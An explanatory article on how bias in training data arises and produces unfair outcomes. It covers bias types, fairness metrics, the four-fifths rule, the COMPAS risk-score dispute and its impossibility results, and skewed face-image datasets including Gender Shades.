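# Bias in training data for language and vision systems, and the unfair outcomes it produces

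## What training data is and the ways it can be biased

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour, such as photographs of people for face recognition software or text, mostly from the web, for a chatbot. Police forces use such systems to search for suspects, and employers use them to screen job applications, so a mistake can lead to someone being jailed overnight or losing a job opportunity. Some of these mistakes come from the training data. A photograph collection may contain few people with dark skin, a hiring archive may reflect the decisions of managers who preferred men, and an arrest log may reflect where officers patrolled more than where crimes happened. These problems are all commonly called "bias in training data", although they have different causes and a remedy for one often does not help with another.

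Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. It learns mostly from crime records rather than text or pictures, but it is relevant here because it makes it unusually easy to see how bias in the data gets recycled. Officers act on the forecasts, and in doing so produce the records that the software learns from in the next round.

### Learning from examples

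People recognise a cat at a glance but cannot write down the rules they use. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) explain in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that this is why developers stopped trying to hand-code such rules and turned to examples. Each example has features (the facts given about it, such as the pixels of a photograph) and usually a label, which is the right answer. The computer looks for a pattern that links features to labels and also holds for new cases.

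A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it makes a prediction for each example, a formula called the loss scores how wrong the prediction was, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the average loss. Then it repeats. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat the population as a mixture of groups. If group k supplies a share αₖ of the examples and suffers an average loss Rₖ, the quantity to minimise is

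R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + αₖRₖ

A group that supplies 5% of the examples therefore carries 5% of the weight. In an example adapted from the same paper, a model must predict the same number for everybody. The true value is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from the true value. With groups of equal size, the best prediction is 0, and each group has a loss of 1. If the −1 group makes up 90% of the examples, the best prediction moves to −0.8. The average loss, which training minimizes, drops from 1 to 0.36, but the minority's loss rises to 3.24 while the majority's falls to 0.04. The effect is stronger if the loss is plain distance, because the best prediction is then −1 as soon as the −1 group is even slightly larger.

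The toy model does badly because one number cannot fit two groups. A more flexible model can learn a separate pattern for each group, but a pattern learned from only a few examples is still uncertain. Barocas and colleagues expect worse performance for a minority because they assume that it differs systematically from the majority in what the model predicts. If the same rule holds for both groups, the model can learn it from the majority's examples, so having few examples from the minority need not hurt performance.

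Language models also learn common things better than rare ones. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, one word or word-piece at a time. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that the expected correction a fact contributes to the parameters is proportional to how often the fact appears. Rare facts change the parameters only occasionally, and later updates from common material tend to overwrite those changes. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested language models on words that were rare in their own training text and found that they did much worse on these than on frequent words. Raising the training text from 10 million to 100 million words, with no increase in model size, improved the results on rare words, so the number of examples matters as well as their share.

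### Three meanings of "bias"

In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) analyzed the topics of 6,520 papers and found that "bias" has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it to mean a social wrong, and others use it to mean a statistical parameter to tune. Three uses cause most of the confusion.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. An estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. Barocas and colleagues give the example of Amazon consistently predicting delivery times a few hours too early, an error that doesn't involve any social group.

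Social prejudice exists in the world the data describe. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call it societal bias, meaning objectionable social structures that data may record with complete accuracy.

Finally, people call a system biased because of how it treats them or what they get from it. Friedman and Nissenbaum built their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems* on this sense. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, restates the definition that a technology is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Neither a systematic error with no unfair outcome nor a single unfair accident meets this definition. Friedman and Nissenbaum also classified biases by origin, and most later lists of sources derive from their classification. Preexisting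 bias comes from society, technical bias from design choices, and emergent bias from use, as when teaching software that rewards competition is used by pupils whose culture values cooperation.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, unite the different uses of "bias" by defining it as deviation from a standard, so anyone who alleges bias must name the standard. In the figures they quote, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers. That deviates from women's share of the population, but whether it also deviates from a moral standard depends on the standard and on how the gap arose. One kind of bias does not guarantee another. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) treats inaccuracy and unequal treatment as separate matters, and adds that a learner must favour some hypotheses over others to conclude anything beyond its examples.

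### From an event to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), the best-known modern account of where bias enters, follows a loan-approval system from data collection to deployment. The table traces one loan along a similar path.

| Stage | What happens to the loan | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A market trader borrows money and repays it | Discrimination has already affected who can afford to repay (historical bias) |
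| Recording | The bank's ledger registers the payments that pass through it | Money paid by another route leaves no trace (label bias) |
| Collection | A team gathers loans from certain branches and years | Some kinds of borrower hardly appear (representation bias) |
| Filtering | Analysts drop incomplete files and merge occupations into broad classes | Unusual borrowers vanish or blur together (representation bias) |
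| Labelling | The team decides what counts as a good borrower | The definition suits some lives better than others (label bias) |
| Training | The model adjusts its parameters to fit the records | Rare patterns weigh little in the average |
| Threshold | The lender picks the score above which it approves | The line falls harder on one group |
| Human use | A loan officer reads the score and grants or refuses | A refusal leaves no repayment record for the next model (feedback loop) |

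Historical bias occurs when data accurately reflect a world that contains past or present discrimination. Suresh and Guttag stress that it arises even with perfect measurement and sampling.

Representation bias means that some groups or situations appear too rarely in the data, or with too little variety, for the model to learn them well. Developers may draw on the wrong population, for instance by using data from Boston to build a model for Indianapolis, or sample the right one unevenly, as when medical records cover only patients ill enough for screening. Mitchell and colleagues describe how uneven sampling is built into lending. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the training data may include only people whom earlier loan officers approved.

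Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome a model learns to predict is a distorted proxy for the outcome of interest, as when arrests are used to measure crime. Suresh and Guttag treat it as part of measurement bias, which also includes distorted features. Label bias is worth distinguishing because a distorted label is, in the words of Barocas and colleagues, "guaranteed to bias the predictions", while a distorted feature may not. This applies only to systematic distortion, since random errors average out with enough data. For example, if a factory monitors one site more closely than the others for errors, that site's workers will look more careless however much data it collects.

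A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Suresh and Guttag draw the whole process as a cycle, though they do not count feedback loops among their seven sources of harm. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a feedback loop, assuming that users abandon a service in proportion to its errors. Two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had almost disappeared from the data.

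The remaining sources of bias on Suresh and Guttag's list arise after the data is collected: using one model for groups that need different ones, choosing training objectives that widen gaps in performance, testing on unrepresentative data, and using the model for a purpose its designers did not intend.

### One loan book with four different faults

A hypothetical lender has two groups of customers. Group A are mostly salaried and group B are mostly market traders, and 90% of borrowers in each group repay. The lender has accurate repayment records for 10,000 past loans, 5,000 from each group, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%. Irregular income is a warning sign in group A, where it usually means lost work, but it has no bearing on repayment among traders. With this much data on each group and a column for occupation, a reasonably flexible model can learn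 the difference, and most applicants from both groups get their loans.

If group B made up only 100 of the 10,000 loans and nothing else changed, the model would learn what irregular income means almost entirely from salaried people, and it would give reliable traders poor scores. This is representation bias, and adding records from more traders would correct it.

Historical bias can occur even when the records are accurate. In a second version of the example, the 5,000 loans are back in the data, but landlords have kept group B out of the good market pitches for decades. Its members have no savings to carry them through a bad month, and only 80% repay. The predictions are correct, and many traders fall below the cut-off. Adding another 5,000 accurate records would show the same gap. Deleting the column that names the group would not remove the bias either, because occupation is a proxy,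 a feature that reveals group membership without naming it.

To illustrate label bias, suppose the true repayment rate is again 90% in both groups, but one in nine of the group B traders who repaid gave cash to a collector whose receipts never reached the database. The lender's system lists these traders as defaulters, so group B's recorded repayment rate is 80%. Real lenders have had a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues note that some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal institutions, which understates the reliability of immigrant communities that lent informally among themselves.

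The landlord and lost-receipt examples produce the same repayment figures, 90% for group A and 80% for group B. Someone has to look for the receipts to tell the two cases apart, because the figures are identical. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns of a related confusion, in which unrepresentative sampling creates correlations that closely resemble those left by historical bias.

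A feedback loop can arise even when the original loan data has no flaws. Suppose the lender updates its estimate for each group from that group's latest year of loans, and a flood closes the market for a season. Repayment among traders falls to 84%, one point under the cut-off, and the lender stops lending to them. After the market reopens, traders could again repay at 90%, but the estimate stays at 84% because the lender has no new repayment records for them. If the estimate had been too high instead, the lender would have made the loans, seen the defaults and corrected it.

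### A perfect record of an unjust world

Suppose a country has long kept one group out of good schools and good jobs, and a dataset covers every resident without error. Is the dataset biased?

Mitchell and colleagues consider a case in which crime is measured perfectly. They agree that the data would be free of statistical bias, but hold that it would still be biased in a normative sense, because crime rates reflect society, including its decisions about what to define as a crime. So if "bias" means social prejudice, even accurate data can be biased, because it records the prejudice that exists in society.

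If bias means unequal treatment or results, we can't tell whether a dataset is biased until somebody uses it. A bank that uses the data to refuse loans will produce unequal results, while a ministry that uses the same data to decide where to build schools may narrow the gap between groups. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes more generally that correct training on representative data can still produce disparate impact, the legal term for a disproportionate adverse effect on a group.

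Even an accurate dataset can teach a system stereotypes, because a learning algorithm has no general way to separate them from patterns people want it to learn, such as the link between smoking and cancer. One could object to calling such a dataset biased, and Barocas and colleagues mostly avoid using the word for social disparities because different fields understand it differently. In 2018 women held 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag (2019) leave it to the people affected to judge whether an image search for "CEO" should return the same proportion of women, and report that Google chose to show a higher one. Danks and London describe cases, such as allocating healthcare, where developers might deliberately train on data that misrepresent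 present conditions in order to avoid prolonging them.

A complete dataset can also have representation bias. A group that makes up 5% of the country makes up 5% of a perfect census, and a model may still learn it less well than the rest of the population.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about biased AI often conflate three claims, namely that the data are skewed, that the outcomes are unequal, and that the skew caused the inequality. To show that data are skewed, an investigator compares them with a stated standard, such as the population the system will serve. Showing that outcomes are unequal requires breaking results down by group, usually as error rates or selection rates. Neither finding establishes the causal claim. Skewed data can be harmless where one rule fits everybody, and a gap can come from something other than the data. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments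 in which adding privacy protection during training, or compressing a model to save space, worsened performance on under-represented examples. Those examples were vulnerable because they were scarce, but the privacy protection or compression caused the additional loss.

It is hard to tell from a dataset alone what caused a difference between groups. Barocas and colleagues imagine a hiring model trained on performance reviews in which one group scores lower. The managers may be prejudiced, the workplace may be hostile, or the difference may stem from unequal schooling, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. Changing the data and retraining with everything else fixed gives better evidence. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of women who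 had heart attacks and retrains, and the model improves. Her co-worker's model rates women as less suitable for laboratory jobs. He adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes, because the labels are ratings by human assessors and the new records reflect the same assessors' judgements.

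## How unfair outcomes are measured, and why the measures conflict

Investigators have to decide what to count before they can say whether outcomes are unequal. Suppose an employer uses software to screen 200 men and 200 women for a job. The table relies on knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed, which no real employer knows.

| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would do the job well | 45 | 30 | 75 |
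| Men who would do it badly | 15 | 110 | 125 |
| Women who would do the job well | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Women who would do it badly | 10 | 140 | 150 |

The common measures divide these counts in different ways.

| Measure | Definition | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who would do the job well | 75/200 = 37.5% | 50/200 = 25% |
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants the software selects | 60/200 = 30% | 40/200 = 20% |
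| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of the unsuitable whom it selects | 15/125 = 12% | 10/150 = 6.7% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of the suitable whom it rejects | 30/75 = 40% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Precision | Share of the selected who are suitable | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 20% ÷ 30%, or 0.67. Precision is also called positive predictive value (PPV).

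A score is calibrated across groups if, at each value, the same share of every group turns out to have the outcome. If 60% of the men who score 7 out of 10 are suitable, then 60% of the women who score 7 should be too. Equal precision does not guarantee this, because it compares only the people selected. In the table, selected men and women are equally likely to be suitable, but 21% of the rejected men would have done the job well, against 12.5% of the rejected women.

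The same 400 decisions look unfair to women when judged by selection rate, but fair when judged by precision or false negative rate. They favour men when judged by false positive rate, because an unsuitable man is nearly twice as likely to get the job as an unsuitable woman.

### The four-fifths rule

Selection rates are more practical than the other measures because an employer can calculate them without knowing who would have done the job well. American regulators based their best-known test on them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, issued the test jointly with three other agencies in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's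 rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the table selected 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The women's rate is 0.67 times the men's, which is below 0.8, so the employer's screen fails the test.

Failing an adverse-impact test shows that one group passed the screen less often than another, by a margin large enough to deserve an explanation. It does not show that anyone intended the gap, or that the software's training data caused it. The employment law firm Ogletree describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ, and distinguishes it from the legal theories of discrimination that may draw on it. The next question is whether the screen measures something the job needs. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) calls this the evergreen question of US civil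 rights law for any screening device.

Passing the rule proves little about how well a screen treats qualified people. The employer in the table could raise the ratio to 1 by choosing 60 women at random. On average, 15 of those 60 would be suitable, and 35 of the 50 suitable women, or 70%, would be rejected. The rule is also lenient when nearly everyone passes the screen. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check, the ratio is 0.92, well within the rule, although the check rejects women five times as often as men.

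When there are few applicants, a single decision can change the ratio substantially. If an employer hires 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.67, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 0.83. Chance alone often produces a gap this wide with 20 people in each group, but would do so only about 2% of the time with 200 in each. The guidelines make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant.

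The rule's legal standing is now in doubt, though this does not affect the ratio as a statistic. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the department's reading of the law, people who challenge a hiring practice must show that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and name an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller gap. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* notes that the opinion does not have the legal force of a court ruling. Even so, the federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

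### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between the other measures became famous through COMPAS, a criminal risk score sold by the company Northpointe. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the software gave each a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In 2016 ProPublica obtained two years of these scores and matched them to court records. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide for users, medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies. The counts for Black and white defendants were as follows.

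| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low-risk score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low-risk score | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk score.

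Northpointe, which later traded as equivant, re-analysed the same data. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Its main evidence was precision, the share of defendants with higher-risk scores who were arrested again. That share was about the same for Black and white defendants, and if anything slightly higher for Black defendants. A judge who read the score the same way for everyone would therefore not be overestimating the risk that Black defendants posed.

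The disparity does not depend on ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that false positive rates also differed among defendants with few earlier offences, including those facing only minor charges. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

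ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended part of its analysis by explaining that ProPublica had kept only people with a full two years of records. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied this cut-off to people with no new arrest but not to people with one. The error left too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall base rate from about 36% to 45%. It also distorts precision, which depends on the proportion of reoffenders in the data. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after the correction, but the exact precision figures that both sides quoted are less reliable.

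### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by arithmetic. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome. A tool with false negative rate FNR correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, which are the true positives.

Precision is the share of flagged people who are true positives. If precision is PPV, then for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. With a precision of 75%, for instance, every three correct flags come with one wrong one. The number of false positives is therefore

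pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides this by the number of people who do not have the outcome, which is (1 − p)N. The N cancels, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are identical for both. Any difference in base rate must then produce a difference in the false positive rate.

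Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%. The tool flags 350 of the 500 people who will reoffend and, because its precision is 0.7, wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who will not, or 30%. In the second group, the base rate is 20%. The tool flags 140 of the 200 people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 60 of the other 800, or 7.5%. Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, although the tool's precision and false negative rate are the same in both.

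In Broward County the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have had equal error rates. But the formula does not determine the particular rates that COMPAS had. If Black defendants had kept their own base rate but had the white group's precision and false negative rate, their false positive rate would have been 38%. The actual figure was 45%, mostly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again than of the white defendants who were.

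Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores, with no cut-off involved. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome. This is stricter than requiring only that a score mean the same thing in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
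- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of those who do not. The two balance conditions make x and y the same for both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

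px + (1 − p)y = p

which rearranges to

y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

With base rates of 50% and 20%, y must equal 1 − x in the first group and (1 − x)/4 in the second. Both equations can hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, so everyone who has the outcome must score 1 and everyone else must score 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can even nearly satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. When the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all the conditions but doesn't help a judge tell individuals apart. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of human judges would not avoid the problem.

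The two results show that an unequal error rate can follow from different base rates, not only from a shortage of records. The previous section described gaps that close when a developer adds records from a neglected group. A gap that follows from different base rates will not close that way unless the extra records make the predictions much more accurate.

### Choosing which measure to equalise

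Since a tool cannot satisfy every measure, somebody has to choose among them. Chouldechova works through three options for COMPAS. One keeps precision equal and equalises false positive rates, but leaves false negative rates unequal. To bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one in this way, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. Another equalises false negative rates but leaves false positive rates unequal, which shifts the unfairness onto people who do not reoffend.

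Chouldechova leans towards the remaining option, at least for some uses, which is to let precision differ between groups. The tool can do this by using a different cut-off for each group, and even a small departure from equal precision allows a wide range of error rates. But "high risk" then no longer means the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows this has an incentive to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's group, which a common score should prevent.

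Which error matters more depends partly on what happens to people who receive each score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which a high-risk score brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk score the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a higher-risk score meant 100 extra days in jail, then at the Broward County rates, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would spend an average of 21 more days in jail than white defendants who would not be arrested again. If a high score instead brings help, such as a place on a support programme, the tool's errors harm people wrongly rated as low risk, and in Broward County white defendants were more often wrongly rated that way.

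ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers but disagreed about what people are owed. Equal precision protects whoever has to rely on the score, and it keeps a given rating from overstating one group's risk. Equal false positive rates protect innocent people, who have little reason to care how often the tool is right about others with the same rating. When a false alarm can mean weeks in jail, the argument for equal false positive rates is strong, and equal precision alone is a weak defence of the tool.

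### When the base rate comes from biased records

The argument so far has taken the base rates as given, but in Broward County they were rates of new arrest, which depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. Chouldechova raises this as a key limitation of her analysis. In the FBI figures she cites, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

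Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 400 people in each reoffend. Police catch 75% of the reoffenders in group A and 60% of those in group B, so the recorded base rates are 30% and 24%. A tool flags 300 people in A and 240 in B, and half of the flagged people in each group are later arrested. It also fails to flag half of the people arrested in each group. Its recorded false positive rates are 21% in A and 16% in B, and its maker could correctly reply that the different base rates force this gap.

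Suppose that police are equally likely to catch a reoffender whether or not the tool flagged that person. Then the 150 flagged people arrested in group A imply 200 actual reoffenders among the 300 flagged, and the 120 arrested in group B imply 200 among the 240. So the tool wrongly flagged 100 of the 600 people in A who did not reoffend, and 40 of the 600 in B. The true precision is 67% in A and 83% in B. A higher-risk rating therefore overstates the danger from group A relative to group B, even though the precision test found no difference between them.

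Here, label bias affects the test as well as the training. The tool's flags are checked against the same records it was trained on, so an auditor who uses only those records cannot detect the fault. A hiring model has the same problem if it is trained and evaluated on ratings from the same managers. Passing a fairness test in such cases shows that a tool agrees equally well with the records for each group. To learn more, an auditor needs evidence from outside the records, such as surveys of crime victims or work samples graded by people who do not know the applicant's identity. Tests of face search are more reliable because the tester knows whose face is in each photograph. They usually measure the share of searches for people not in the database that return someone (FPIR) and the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person (TPIR).

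### Small samples and hidden subgroups

Even with trustworthy records, error rates are hard to compare when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes three false matches in 1,000 tests on one group and one in 1,000 tests on another. The measured rate is three times as high for the first group, but if the true rates were equal, four errors would still split at least that unevenly about 62% of the time. With ten times as many tests, 30 errors against 10 would be strong evidence of a difference, because equal true rates would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 450 tries.

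A result of zero errors is also easy to overinterpret. A system with a true error rate of 1% will pass 300 independent tests without a mistake about one time in 20. Zero errors in 300 tests therefore cannot rule out an error rate close to 1%, which would produce about 10,000 errors in a million searches. When rates are this low, a report needs to include the number of tests and the absolute rates along with any ratio.

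Averages can also hide unfair treatment, because a system can treat women and Black people acceptably overall while treating Black women badly. Suppose a screening system considers 100 people from each of four groups.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| White applicants | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
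| Both races | 90 of 200 (45%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) |

The screen passes the four-fifths rule by both race and sex, with an impact ratio of 0.89 for each. Neither of these standard comparisons shows that Black women have a selection rate of 30%, compared with 50% for both Black men and white women, a ratio of 0.6.

The argument over COMPAS likewise focused mostly on race, and mostly on Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of women with the same rating. The score was therefore badly calibrated by sex, though roughly calibrated by race, and it overstated the risk that women posed. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) later reported evidence that the tool had a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants, whom the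 original comparison of error rates had left out.

Smaller groups bring back the problem of small samples. In ProPublica's statistical model of who received a higher-risk score, Native Americans had the largest racial effect, with odds about four times those of comparable white defendants. The margin of error runs from slightly lower odds than white defendants to 18 times as high, so the estimate establishes almost nothing. The estimate for Black defendants was much smaller, at 1.6 times the odds, and far more certain. Checking many subgroups also produces more false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect one apparent disparity even if the system treats everyone alike. Naming the subgroups in advance and collecting extra test cases for the smallest ones reduces both problems.

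## Who and what is missing from image datasets, and whether balancing them helps

A face recognition system learns from many photographs of each person, labelled by name, and on the web these are mostly available for celebrities. Developers have therefore built many of the large public face datasets by downloading pictures of well-known people and using software to find and crop the faces. Both steps affect who ends up in the data. Fame is not spread evenly by sex, race or country, and Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that systematic errors in the face-finding software carry over into the dataset, because the faces it misses are left out.

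People whose pictures appear in image datasets rarely agreed to be included. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, looked at 27 datasets of people used in fairness tests. Most came from the web, only four mention consent, and the creators of seven have withdrawn them, usually without giving a reason. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts that the creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures, withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu published an audit.

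### Who is in the pictures

The table shows the make-up of six well-known datasets. The figures for LFW, IJB-A and Adience come from Buolamwini and Gebru. Those for VGGFace2 and MS1MV2 are counts from *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020). Xiang and colleagues quote estimates for COCO.

| Dataset | Contents | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
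| LFW | Celebrity faces | About 77.5% male and 83.5% white |
| IJB-A | 500 public figures | 79.6% lighter-skinned; 4.4% darker-skinned women |
| Adience | 2,194 people with usable photographs | 86.2% lighter-skinned; 7.4% darker-skinned women |
| VGGFace2 | 8,631 people, 3.1 million images | 40.3% women |
| MS1MV2 | 85,742 people, 5.8 million images | 59,563 people labelled male, 22,499 labelled female |
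| COCO | Everyday scenes and objects | About 48% of images from North America, 34% from Europe, 3% from Africa |

The gender figures for MS1MV2 are based on predictions because the dataset has no gender labels. Albiero and colleagues ran a gender classifier on every photograph and assigned a person a gender if at least 75% of that person's photographs received the same prediction. This left 3,680 people unclassified, and 27% of the rest were classified as women.

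COCO underrepresents some places as well as some people. About 89% of its images come from high-income countries, so a model trained on it gets few examples of kitchens, streets or shops in poorer countries. Only 3% of the images come from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's population.

LFW and IJB-A served mainly as tests. Unlike skewed training data, a skewed test does harm by hiding errors that a system already makes. Buolamwini and Gebru mention a system with 97.35% accuracy on LFW and no breakdown by race or sex. If the test followed the dataset's proportions, a system that was correct on 99% of white faces and 89% of all others would get the same score. The US government released IJB-A as the most geographically diverse face set then available, yet four-fifths of the people in it had lighter skin.

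### How a model can exaggerate its data

A model's output can be more skewed than the data it was trained on. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a model that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures, but only 16% of the cooks the model reported in new pictures. Zhao and colleagues call this bias amplification.

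To measure it, they give each activity a score for each gender. For cooking and women, the score is

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

where c counts the pictures. A score above one half means that the activity leans towards women. Amplification is the score in the model's output minus the score in the training data, and for cooking it is 0.84 − 0.66, or 0.18. The new pictures should contain men in the same proportion as the training pictures, so at least 17 of every 100 cooks must have been men whom the model called women.

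Training a model to be right as often as possible can lead it to exaggerate a skew in its data. Suppose that two-thirds of cooks are women, and that the cook's gender is clear in half the cooking pictures and uncertain in the other half. On the clear pictures, the model correctly labels 33% of the cooks as men. The skew matters most on the uncertain pictures, which give little evidence of gender, so the best single guess is always "woman". Overall, the model labels 16.5% of the cooks as men, close to the figure that Zhao and colleagues found.

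Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. A second experiment used COCO to link objects with the gender of people nearby and found an average amplification of 3.6 points. Activities that were already lopsided tended to become more so. The share of men among people serving fell from 40% in the training data to 12% in the output, while their share among people tuning rose from 88% to 100%.

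Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the model's output to keep each activity's gender ratio close to the ratio in the training data. This removed 40.5% of the amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But even a perfect correction of this kind would only bring the share of male cooks back to 33%, the share in the training data.

### Gender Shades

In the best-known audit of computer vision, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist assigned each face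 its final skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification with six types. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The people in the portraits faced the camera in steady light, so awkward poses are unlikely to explain the difference.

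Guessing gender puts one photograph into one of two categories, while recognising a face requires deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), an overview of work at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, notes that press coverage generally missed this distinction. The 34.7% figure measures errors in guessing gender, not how often a face search picks out the wrong Black woman.

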